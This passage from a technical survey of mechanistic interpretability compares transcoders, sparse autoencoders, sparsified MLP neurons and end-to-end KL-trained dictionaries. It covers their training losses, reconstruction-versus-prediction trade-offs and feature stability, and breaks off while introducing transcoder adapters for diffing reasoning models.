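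### Why the transcoder came out ahead

The result seems surprising because the transcoder has to learn a nonlinear function, while the SAE only has to reconstruct its own input. The testbed also suits the SAE, since every output is a sparse sum of fixed vectors and the dictionary has room for all of them, exactly as the SAE assumes. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the training target. They argue that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the computation, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across all its inputs, which rules out many such solutions.

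The form of the encoder may also explain part of the gap. The original neurons apply a linear map to $x$ and keep the largest results. The transcoder does the same, so its error would be zero if it copied the true keys and values. The SAE's encoder must use one linear step to infer, from a 256-dimensional vector, which eight of 8,192 overlapping values produced it. It could pick the wrong ones even if its decoder contained the true values.

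Korznikov and colleagues point out that the transcoder still outperforms the SAE when four or 16 features are active, or under the other sparsity rules, even though it no longer has exactly the layer's form. But in all these variants a linear readout of $x$ still identifies the right neurons, and the SAE still has to undo the sum. Transcoders may have less of an advantage on an ordinary dense MLP, which would fit the much smaller gap in *DifFRACT*.

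The transcoder also recovers the true vectors only partly. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true one has only half of its squared length in the true direction, yet the error is about 1%. Rare neurons are a likely reason, because they count as much as common ones in the average similarity but add little to the total error. This would match earlier tests by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations, where SAEs recovered mainly the most frequent directions.

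Another experiment on the same model shows that imitating a layer's computation doesn't make a component readable. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to predict the sparse layer's output from its input, with plain squared error and no sparsity limit. This objective is close to a transcoder's loss without the bottleneck. The MLP reached a normalised error of 0.078, but its neurons were polysemantic. On average, about 150 of the sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron responded to a mixture of patterns involving the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

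The testbed's main limit is its scale. The model's neurons deal with surface syntax, character states and simple storytelling conventions, and Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond the model. Its MLPs are also sparse by design, whereas researchers use transcoders on real models mainly because those models' MLPs are dense.

### Ordinary neurons as a baseline

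Real models have no known set of correct features to check against, but the MLP's own neurons can be used instead of learned features with little or no training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work underrated these neurons because researchers often compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no special meaning. The neurons in the middle of the MLP each pass through a nonlinearity, which makes the network's features more likely to align with them. On sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", circuits built from these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, around 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form,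 making the circuit roughly as compact as one built from SAE features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, turned neurons into a direct competitor to transcoders. The models they studied have gated MLPs, where the activity of neuron $i$ is the product of two readings of the input:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

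The function $\sigma$ behaves much like a ReLU, so a neuron is strongly active only when its gate reading is clearly positive. The other reading can be positive or negative, so a neuron can write either its output vector or its negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these two cases as separate units. When activity is high, the input pattern is approximately $w_i^{\text{up}} + w_i^{\text{gate}}$ for one unit and $w_i^{\text{up}} - w_i^{\text{gate}}$ for the other.

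They then kept only the most active neurons at each token, usually between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. On its own this works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the FVU was above 1, worse than always returning the average output. A likely reason is that Gemma normalises each MLP's output, so dropping neurons upsets the scale of what remains. Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected for this with a linear map:

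$$\hat{y} = W \tilde{y} + b$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the output of the remaining neurons. The matrix $W$ starts as the identity and is trained on a loss that combines reconstruction error with the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. For Gemma 3 4B, $W$ has about 6.6 million parameters per layer, compared with 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,144 features.

### Better predictions from worse reconstructions

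Ameisen and colleagues had reported that neurons did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result without the correction. When they applied it, the sparsified neurons did better than transcoders on prediction, with a lower KL divergence, but their reconstruction error was still considerably higher. This pattern held across the models they tested.

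The two measures can disagree because, as Braun and colleagues objected, squared error does not account for which directions matter to later layers. Suppose the true output is (3, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A copy of (3, 0.5) has a squared error of 0.25 but halves the second number, while a copy of (1, 1) has a squared error of 4 but leaves the predictions unchanged.

Something similar seems to happen with sparsified neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a direct linear path from the layer's input, and then an extra learned vector for each neuron, the reconstruction error fell but KL did not improve. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn lowers the reconstruction error but is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

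The comparison with transcoders is not quite even, because the loss for the neurons' correction includes KL, while transcoders normally learn from reconstruction alone. Some of the neurons' lead may therefore come from the training target. A fairer test would also train the transcoders briefly on KL. The neuron versions all had KL in their loss, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons among them, and there too better reconstruction did not lead to better predictions.

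In a sort test of interpretability, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores. In attribution graphs, some transcoders also had a higher replacement score than neurons at practical levels of sparsity.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

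Shabalin and Piotrowski compared attribution graphs made from neurons with graphs made from transcoders and found that many of the nodes were nearly the same. They therefore defined a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose input pattern and output direction both closely match those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 for each. These features form a distinct cluster in most of the 13 public transcoders they examined.

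Neuron features make up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of activations. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they are 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of the activations. In the 27B version, they are 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features are less common near the start of the network. Their share of activations also varies between transcoders, from 14% to 59% over the second half of each model at the stricter threshold.

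A neuron feature is only an approximate copy of its neuron. In the Gemma 3 4B layer studied most closely, it is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. Larger dictionaries cover more of the neurons, up to a point. A transcoder on that layer matched 78% of the neurons' output directions with 32,000 features and 93% with 256,000, but a million features brought no further gain.

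A transcoder that starts from random weights and never receives the MLP's internal activations still learns many of the MLP's neurons. This supports the idea that training a component to predict a layer's output from its input teaches it something about the layer's real computation. It also means that much of a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train duplicates neurons already available in the MLP.

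### What happens to the other features

One way to tell whether a feature reflects the original model or an accident of training is to retrain the interpretable component from different random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Llama 3 8B also appeared in a second one. They suggested treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a definitive list of what the model uses.

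Shabalin and Piotrowski ran this test on TopK transcoders. At 32,000 features, about 94% of neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with roughly 9% of other features. At a million features, these figures were about 91% and 1%. The million-feature dictionary contained only 22,000 stable features, slightly more than the 20,480 units obtained by counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once for each sign.

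They also trained a pair of SAEs on the same layer's output, so the two local targets can be compared in a real model. With 262,144 features and 64 active, 4.8% of SAE features recurred, against about 8% for transcoders of the same size and sparsity. Predicting the output from the input seems to determine more of the features, but most remain arbitrary.

The paper's abstract goes further and states that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but the appendix contains an exception. Some of the transcoders used JumpReLU, a version of ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature. At 262,144 features, these had 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four in five of the stable features were not copies of neurons. The paper does not explain these features, which could be real combinations of neurons or patterns in the text that any training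 run would find.

The features' random starting points explain some of the instability. In a TopK transcoder, the input patterns of features that matched a neuron ended training with almost no similarity to their starting directions. The input patterns of the other features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to theirs, compared with about 0.02 for typical unrelated vectors of the same dimension. In the JumpReLU run, however, most of the active features moved substantially, whether or not they matched a neuron.

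When Shabalin and Piotrowski set the initial input patterns to neuron directions, the share of features with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Two dictionaries can therefore reach the same loss on the local target while differing in most of their features.

The Jacobian, or table of slopes, gives a test that doesn't depend on repeated training. For a transcoder it is a sum over the active features $A(x)$:

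$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i \in A(x)} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

In the same Gemma layer, the cosine similarity between this table and the MLP's own was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the other features together gave only about 0.05. Even 0.3 is low, because with the best possible rescaling, the table would account for about 9% of the squared size of the MLP's slopes. A component with a few dozen active features cannot match the MLP's whole table, but in later layers the same number of raw neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

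This test is biased towards neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and a feature that copies an active neuron reproduces one of those terms. A feature that summarises the joint effect of many neurons could be accurate for large changes and still do badly on small ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they did not test faithfulness under interventions in general.

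One case study, on addition in Llama 3.1 8B, did remove features. Earlier work had traced the skill largely to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing these neurons reduces accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In one transcoder for that layer, 87 features write to the same part of the output. Removing all of them reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons reduced it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The paper describes the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. This is hard to reconcile with the much larger drop in accuracy when all 87 were removed than when only the 63 were. The 24 may act as a backup for the others.

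### Word pairs and the colour red

Transcoders are clearly better than neurons at isolating some specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked for the single unit in the first six layers that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that activates this unit most strongly contains the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the selected transcoder units and none of the selected neurons.

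Simple classifiers reading a few neurons could still detect the pairs almost perfectly, but no individual neuron was devoted to a pair. Training details also matter. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder had a matching top example for 21.7% of the pairs and a plain TopK transcoder for 2.6%, though the two did about equally well as classifiers. The transcoders' advantage over neurons doesn't extend to every concept. On a standard set of 113 classification tasks, covering topics such as sentiment, programming code and factual knowledge, neurons matched or outperformed transcoders in every model.

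Transcoders can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", the relevant neurons in one layer include one that responds to both "red" and "transparent", one that responds to colour words in general, and one that responds to similar-sounding words like "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder for that layer had features whose most strongly activating examples all contained the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors approximated one of these features with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Such a feature is easier to interpret than any of the neurons it combines, as one would hope under the superposition hypothesis. But it is unclear to what extent the original model represents such features.

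### Patterns that come from the text

Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomised Transformers often score about as well as SAEs trained on real ones. The most natural explanation is that language is full of patterns that a component could pick up even if the model had never learned to use them. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may also amplify the sparse structure it passes on from the text, or create more. By contrast, they cite an experiment on chess in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be a rare and separate pattern in the input, as an unusual word is.

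The transcoder loss screens out some irrelevant structure. If a pattern in the input has no effect on the MLP's output, detecting it doesn't help to predict $y$, whereas an SAE on the residual stream can lower its loss by representing anything that varies. But neither loss depends on what happens after the layer. If an MLP's output differs slightly whenever "social security" appears, a feature for that pair reduces the squared error even if the difference has no effect on any later layer. Local targets therefore train a component to represent structure that is present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Distinguishing the structure the model uses from the rest requires running the later layers, either after training, to see what removing a feature does, or during training, with the model's final output in the loss.

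## Copying the original model's output probabilities

In end-to-end training, the component's output replaces the original activation, the rest of the model runs as usual, and the loss measures how far the final next-token probabilities are from the original model's. This loss doesn't reward preserving information that no later layer uses, which addresses the main criticism of squared error. But end-to-end training takes more compute, and it constrains the model's internal states less, because many different activations can lead to the same prediction.

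### One training step

Each step begins with an ordinary run of the original model on a stretch of text. This run supplies the activation $a$ at the chosen layer and the model's next-token probabilities $y$ at each position. The component encodes and rebuilds $a$, and the result $\hat a$ takes the place of $a$ in a second run. The remaining layers, written here as one function $F$ that ends in logits, turn $\hat a$ into new probabilities $\hat y$. Braun and colleagues, who introduced this way of training SAEs, use the loss

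$$\hat y = \text{softmax}(F(\hat a)), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = KL(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\|f\|_1$$

where $f$ is the sparse code and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

The gradient of the loss passes back through the later layers to the component, but the optimiser changes only the component's weights. If the model's weights changed too, the finished component would describe an altered model, as happens with methods that adapt the model to the SAE. Because attention in the later layers mixes information between positions, the loss at one token also reflects errors in the activations of earlier tokens.

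No term in this loss compares $\hat a$ with $a$.

### A useful coordinate and a useless one

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is either +10 or −10, and the output does not depend on it. The second is either +1 or −1, and it sets the difference between two tokens' logits to +2 or −2. The component can keep only one coordinate and replaces the other with its average, 0.

Keeping the first coordinate costs a squared error of 1, and keeping the second costs 100, so training on squared error keeps the useless one. The model then gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, although the original gave them about 0.88 and 0.12. The KL divergence is

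$$0.88 \ln\frac{0.88}{0.5} + 0.12 \ln\frac{0.12}{0.5} \approx 0.33$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Keeping the second coordinate instead leaves the predictions unchanged, for a KL of 0. A loss that added squared error to $\alpha$ times KL would favour the useful coordinate only if $\alpha$ were above about 300, so the weighting of a mixed loss matters a great deal.

The same contrast holds in general. Let $\delta = \hat a - a$ be the reconstruction error at a position, and let $J$ be the table of slopes of the logits with respect to the activation. Squared error is $\delta^{\top}\delta$. For small errors, the KL divergence at that position is approximately

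$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} J^{\top}\big(\text{diag}(y) - y y^{\top}\big) J\,\delta$$

Unlike squared error, this loss weights each direction by how much it moves the predicted probabilities. If a direction has no effect on the logits, $J\delta$ is zero and the component can put anything there without changing the loss. This removes the waste in the two-coordinate example but leaves part of the component's output undetermined.

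### Which distribution comes first

The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters more when they differ sharply. Suppose the original model gives two tokens 50% each, and the model with the component gives them 99% and 1%. With the original's distribution first, the divergence is 1.61, because the altered model gives only 1% to a token that has 50% in the original. With the altered model's distribution first, it is 0.64. If the two models swapped predictions, the two values would swap too. Putting the original first therefore penalises the altered model more heavily for giving very little probability to tokens that are likely under the original, while putting it second penalises the altered model more heavily for giving probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the original.

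Braun and colleagues and Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, write the altered distribution first in the divergence. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the original first in their formula for Google's open suite of components. All three separate the distributions with a comma, which leaves some doubt about which order their code uses, because the standard function in PyTorch, a machine learning library, takes the approximating distribution as its first argument but computes the divergence with the target first. The order probably matters little for a good component, since both orders reduce to the same formula when errors are small. In the two-coordinate example, where the error is large, the reverse order gives 0.43 instead of 0.33.

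In either order, KL measures agreement with the original model rather than how well the text is predicted. For example, *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with squared error but used gradients to select, for each token, the layer that most influenced the prediction. Inserting this SAE's output lowered the cross-entropy by 0.20, so the altered model predicted the text better than the original did, but its KL divergence was 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

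Zeng and colleagues then froze the encoder and finetuned the decoder on squared error plus KL divergence, with the original model's distribution as the first argument. The KL divergence fell to 98, while the cross-entropy rose to 0.07 above the original model's. If the aim is to explain the original model, including its mistakes, the finetuned version is more faithful even though it predicts the text less well.

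### Fewer features for the same predictions

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at three depths, with the most detailed comparison at layer 6, halfway through the model. Each SAE started with 46,080 features and was trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. They compared three kinds of SAE, all trained with an L1 sparsity penalty. The baseline used squared error at the SAE's own layer, the second used the end-to-end loss above, and the third added a penalty on errors in later layers to the end-to-end loss.

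The main comparison at layer 6 uses one SAE of each kind. These SAEs have similar effects on the model's cross-entropy, which is 3.139 without any SAE.

| Training target | Active features per token | Live features | Cross-entropy increase | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| Output probabilities | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
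| Output probabilities and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

The results are similar for SAEs with about 40 active features. The local SAE increased cross-entropy by 0.228, the purely end-to-end one by 0.099, and the end-to-end version with the added penalty by 0.124. From 50 to 300 active features, both end-to-end kinds had less than 45% of the local SAE's increase.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, with the largest difference at layer 2, because more of the model has to be run after that layer. More compute does not seem to close the gap for local SAEs, since doubling their training data or enlarging their dictionary by two-thirds made no noticeable difference.

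Local SAEs are also more likely to have several features with nearly the same direction, a sign that one concept has split into finer ones. For example, the local SAE at layer 6 had separate features for "by" in phrases like "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". The SAE trained on outputs and later activations had features that responded to "by" or "from" across a broad range of contexts. Such fine distinctions can help reconstruct an activation even if they barely affect the next-token prediction.

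Layer 10 has a real counterpart to the useless coordinate. Its activations vary most along one direction, which is nearly the same as that of some extremely large values at the first token of each text. On a map of the two dictionaries, Braun and colleagues found a region with 593 features from the local SAE and only two from the SAE with the later-layer penalty. The features in this region all point partly away from the dominant direction.

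To test whether the model uses this direction, the researchers replaced the activation's value along it with a value from another text at every token except the first. The KL divergence was 0.01, the smallest among the 30 directions with the most variation. The local SAE accurately reproduced the activation's values along this direction. The other SAE reproduced them well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262), with little effect on the model's predictions.

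### Are the features as readable?

To compare interpretability, Braun and colleagues ran a simulation test on about 200 features per SAE, using five of each feature's strongest examples for the explainer and 20 strongly activating ones for the scorer. The published comparison covers local SAEs and those trained on both outputs and later activations, but not the purely end-to-end version.

The two kinds of SAE scored about the same at all three depths when they had a similar number of active features. The end-to-end SAEs scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6 when the two kinds had a similar cross-entropy increase, with no significant difference at layer 10. They were also sparser in this second comparison, which may account for their advantage. Their better predictions did not come with a measurable loss of readability on this test, but the test uses only strong activations,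 which tend to make features look more precise than they are.

### Different internal states, similar outputs

The purely end-to-end SAE reproduced the original activations much worse than the local SAE, both at its own layer and at every later one. This is partly because its output vectors were too short. At layer 6, excluding the first token, they averaged only 31% of the originals' length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. At layer 10, the figures were 15% and 91%.

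Such shrinking does limited damage to predictions because GPT-2 normalises the input each layer takes from the residual stream, which largely undoes a change of scale. The L1 penalty encourages the shrinking. The features' output directions have a fixed length, so reducing feature activations lowers the penalty and also shortens the output vector. The shrinking still changes the computation, because later layers add their usual outputs to a much shorter vector, and so contribute a larger share of the total.

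Scale explains only part of the difference between the end-to-end and local SAEs. Normalising the activations before the comparison improved the end-to-end SAEs' results considerably, but the local SAE still did better. The end-to-end SAEs also reproduced the activations' directions less accurately.

When Braun and colleagues retrained the SAEs with a different random seed, the purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features, which is another warning sign. This would be expected if the loss leaves many directions undetermined. In that case, two dictionaries can match the original model's predictions equally well while sending different vectors into the later layers, and a researcher who trained only one would have no reason to suspect the other existed.

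The proposed repair adds the squared error at all later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = KL(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\|f\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \|\hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|^2$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, $\hat a^{(k)}$ and $a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ with and without the SAE, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The sum leaves out the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can discard information there that does not affect later activations.

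With this term, the errors in later layers were almost the same as the local SAE's, and a second seed produced similar features. The SAE kept most of its advantage in sparsity and took almost no longer to train than the purely end-to-end version. This stability is only relative, since Paulo and Belrose found few features in common between two large local SAEs, but the term clearly reduced the arbitrariness that KL alone had introduced.

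The new term also brings back some of the original problem. The residual stream carries information forward, so the ±10 coordinate would appear at every later layer unless one of them cancelled it, and dropping it would add a squared error of 100 at each. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this term may encourage features with less effect on the output. They used a weight of 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but only 0.05 at layer 10, which may be why the SAE at layer 10 could ignore the dominant direction. They did little tuning of this loss and expected other weightings to work better.

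Even a perfect match at every layer would not rule out a different mechanism, for the same reason as in the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal.

### When the measure becomes the target

Before end-to-end training was introduced, researchers often judged SAEs by how much they raised the model's cross-entropy. End-to-end training optimises a closely related quantity, which invites the objection, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. A small increase in cross-entropy was encouraging in a local SAE partly because the SAE had not been trained to achieve it.

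Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance. On this view, the increase in cross-entropy measures part of what an explanation should achieve, so it makes sense to directly optimise it or a close proxy such as KL divergence.

This is a reasonable defence of the target, but a good cross-entropy score after end-to-end training still mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. Evidence for the features has to come from quantities outside the loss, and the purely end-to-end SAE did badly on two of them, later activations and stability between seeds. The repaired version adds later activations to the loss, so they are no longer an independent check either. The seed comparison and the interpretability scores are still independent, and the repaired version did well on both.

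### A short finetune

The training times above understate how much more compute end-to-end training needs when a project trains many SAEs. A local SAE needs only stored activations, which can be collected by running the model up to the chosen layer, and one run can supply several SAEs. End-to-end training needs the later layers at every step and a separate run for each SAE. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a model's middle layer, end-to-end training could use up to 48 times as much compute to run the language model. This estimate multiplies a factor of 4 for two forward passes and a backward pass, 2 for running all the layers instead of half, and 6 for running the model separately for each SAE.

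Karvonen's alternative is to train on squared error almost to the end and add KL only for the last 25 million tokens, about 0.5–10% of a typical training run. The loss for this last stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \alpha\, KL(\hat y, y)\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|a - \hat a\|^2}{KL(\hat y, y)}$$

The squared error here applies at the SAE's own layer, unlike in Braun and colleagues' repaired loss. Training recomputes $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. The total therefore always has the same numerical value as the squared error, so the learning rate and any sparsity penalty can stay on the same scale as before. The gradient is different:

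$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a - \hat a\|^2\,\Big(\nabla \ln \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \nabla \ln KL(\hat y, y)\Big)$$

A 1% reduction in KL counts as much as a 1% reduction in squared error, however large either loss is. This avoids choosing a fixed weight, which would be difficult because Karvonen saw ratios between the two losses from 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of activations.

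The finetune reduced the SAEs' cross-entropy increase by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, another open Google model, Karvonen compared finetuned SAEs with end-to-end SAEs, which were trained on KL and squared error throughout, using 500 million tokens for each. The finetuned SAEs did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active features, and took about half as long to train. With 20 active features, they did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, an SAE trained on squared error alone matched the end-to-end SAE, perhaps because having more active features reduces the need to select useful information over useless information.

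In the finetuning stage, KL alone gave almost the same cross-entropy as the mixture but a considerably worse squared error. The mixture therefore keeps the SAE's output closer to the original activations with little effect on cross-entropy. Unlike the later-layer penalty, however, it also trains the SAE to reconstruct parts of the activations that no later layer uses.

A finetune this short probably does not replace most of the dictionary. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the benefit. A small linear correction after the SAE achieved about 60%, but adding one to an already finetuned SAE brought almost no further gain. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple source of error that several methods can correct. The linear correction that made sparsified neurons competitive with transcoders may work similarly. If so, a large part of the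 improvement comes from adjusting the features' outputs, and the improvement is weak evidence that the features themselves describe the model better.

### Mixed results on interpretability tasks

Karvonen also tested finetuned SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tests that covers more than reconstruction. One measures whether single features track known concepts. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing feature values can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. A third tests whether removing selected features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation.

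For SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the finetune substantially improved results on the concept test and RAVEL but worsened them on the test of misleading correlations. Results for TopK SAEs changed less, and less consistently, in roughly the opposite pattern. They improved somewhat on removing correlations and declined on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because their sparsity penalty makes feature activations systematically too small and their reconstructions were worse to begin with.

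SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse on several of these tests, including RAVEL and the removal of misleading correlations, although their cross-entropy was similar. Karvonen suggests that this is because end-to-end training has to process whole sequences, so each batch contains related tokens, whereas local training can shuffle activations from many texts. This explanation seems incomplete, because all the SAEs in this comparison, including those trained on squared error, received the same data in the same order. For the explanation to hold, the end-to-end loss would have to be unusually sensitive to related tokens. In a separate check on finetuning, increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 sequences made no significant difference.

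Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end features may be closer to what the model uses, and that the tests may favour neatly separated human concepts over entangled but accurate ones. The results fit this explanation no better than a simpler one, that matching the output leaves the features arbitrary. The features in Braun and colleagues' purely end-to-end SAEs varied between seeds, which favours the simpler explanation, but Karvonen's SAEs also had squared error in their loss and may have been more stable.

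### Preserving what a linear probe can read

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) uses a target between matching activations and matching outputs. It measures whether simple linear probes, rather than the model's later layers, make the same predictions from the rebuilt activation as from the original.

Let the rows of $X$ be the activations at $n$ tokens, and let $y$ now stand for the values of some property at those tokens. A ridge probe is a linear predictor with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Let $G = XX^{\top}$ be the table of dot products between the activations. The best ridge probe then predicts $K_X y$, where

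$$K_X = G\,(G + n\lambda I)^{-1}$$

This matrix turns any property into the predictions that a probe could make from these activations. Fitting a new probe to the rebuilt activations $\hat X$ gives $K_{\hat X}$, and the training loss penalises the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\|X - \hat X\|^2}{\|X\|^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\|(K_X - K_{\hat X})\,Y\|^2}{\|K_X Y\|^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

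In the language-model experiments, the columns of $Y$ are random targets, so the method needs no labels. It also doesn't need the model's later layers, and when training on stored activations, each SAE training step takes only about 21% more compute.

The squared-error term is necessary. If the SAE rotated every activation in the same way, newly fitted probes would do as well as before and the second term would be zero, but the frozen model's layers could not process the rotated vectors correctly.

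In the two-coordinate example, this target reduces the earlier problem but doesn't solve it. With $\lambda = 1$, dropping a coordinate with variance $s^2$ adds a loss of $\big(s^2/(s^2 + 1)\big)^2$. This is 0.98 for the ±10 coordinate and 0.25 for the ±1 coordinate, so the ratio falls from 100:1 to about 4:1, but the component still keeps the useless ±10 coordinate. Deshpande proves more generally that when the only constraint is the number of directions kept, random targets lead to the same choice of directions as squared error. Giving chosen targets extra weight can change the choice, but this requires knowing in advance which information matters, whereas end-to-end training derives this from the model's later layers.

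The new term did make a difference under a different kind of constraint, a sparse code. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, one in each pair with the term and one without. The term reduced the discrepancy between probe predictions on held-out text by 10.6–11.4% and slightly reduced the squared error. About two-thirds of random targets were noticeably easier to recover with the term, and about a tenth were harder.

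The effect on the model's own predictions was small, with KL divergence (original distribution first) 1.0–2.6% lower in the three pairs. On a test where the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, accuracy was 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs than with ordinary ones. In a single pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five features were also very slightly worse at detecting known concepts. Keeping information available to a new probe is therefore a different goal from keeping it in the form the model's existing layers use, and neither guarantees features that match human concepts.

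### Use in open SAE suites

End-to-end SAEs still appear as a baseline in new research. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares ways of steering a model's behaviour through its features, with every method allowed the same shift in the output distribution. The paper's own method gained the most in 15 of 16 model-task combinations, and the end-to-end SAE did slightly better in the other, on Pythia-160M.

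The large public collections that most researchers download rely mainly on local targets. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. McDougall and colleagues trained its SAEs on squared error and then gave "a select few" a short end-to-end finetune. Their loss generalises Karvonen's with a parameter $\beta$ for the relative weight of KL:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\, KL}{1 + \beta}$$

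Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training on squared error, and $\beta = 1$ gives equal weights, as in Karvonen's version. The paper reports no separate results for the finetuned components. The model card for one part of the suite, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, sorts the components by type and location but does not mark which ones were finetuned using the model's outputs.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes SAEs trained only with local losses. They reconstruct the residual stream with 50 or 100 active features, and an auxiliary loss keeps features from going permanently inactive. The suite has 544 SAEs, two for each of 272 layers across seven models. At that scale, collecting activations once and reusing them saves considerable compute, although finetuning each SAE on 25 million tokens would add far less compute than full end-to-end training.

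## Copying a different model

The targets described so far come from the model that contains the component. A component in one model can also learn to reproduce a different model. If the two are closely related, such as the same model before and after further training, the component mainly has to learn the difference between them, which may be much simpler than either model. Similar training can couple an ordinary model to a more readable one. The next section covers a separate case, in which teacher models supply the labels for a layer of named concepts.

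### An adapter beside each MLP

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) uses this approach to study reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers often make a reasoning model by finetuning a base model, so the two have the same architecture but different weights. A transcoder adapter is a transcoder that runs in parallel with one of the base model's MLPs and supplies what finetuning changed.

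The replacement model takes its attention and embeddings from the reasoning model (the target) and its MLPs from the base model. At layer $\ell$ it computes

$$\hat h'_\ell = \hat h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}_{\text{target}}(\hat h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \text{MLP}^{\ell}_{\text{base}}(\hat h'_\ell) + T^{\ell}(\hat h'_\ell)$$

where $\hat h_\ell$ is the replacement model's residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $T^\ell$ is the adapter. Training changes only the adapters. The replacement model would match the target exactly if every adapter computed

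$$T^{\ell}(x) = \text{MLP}^{\ell}_{\text{target}}(x) - \text{MLP}^{\ell}_{\text{base}}(x)$$

An adapter therefore has nothing to learn where finetuning made no change. It also doesn't explain the base MLP, which still does most of the computation.

### The bridging loss

The training loss has four terms for faithfulness and one for sparsity:

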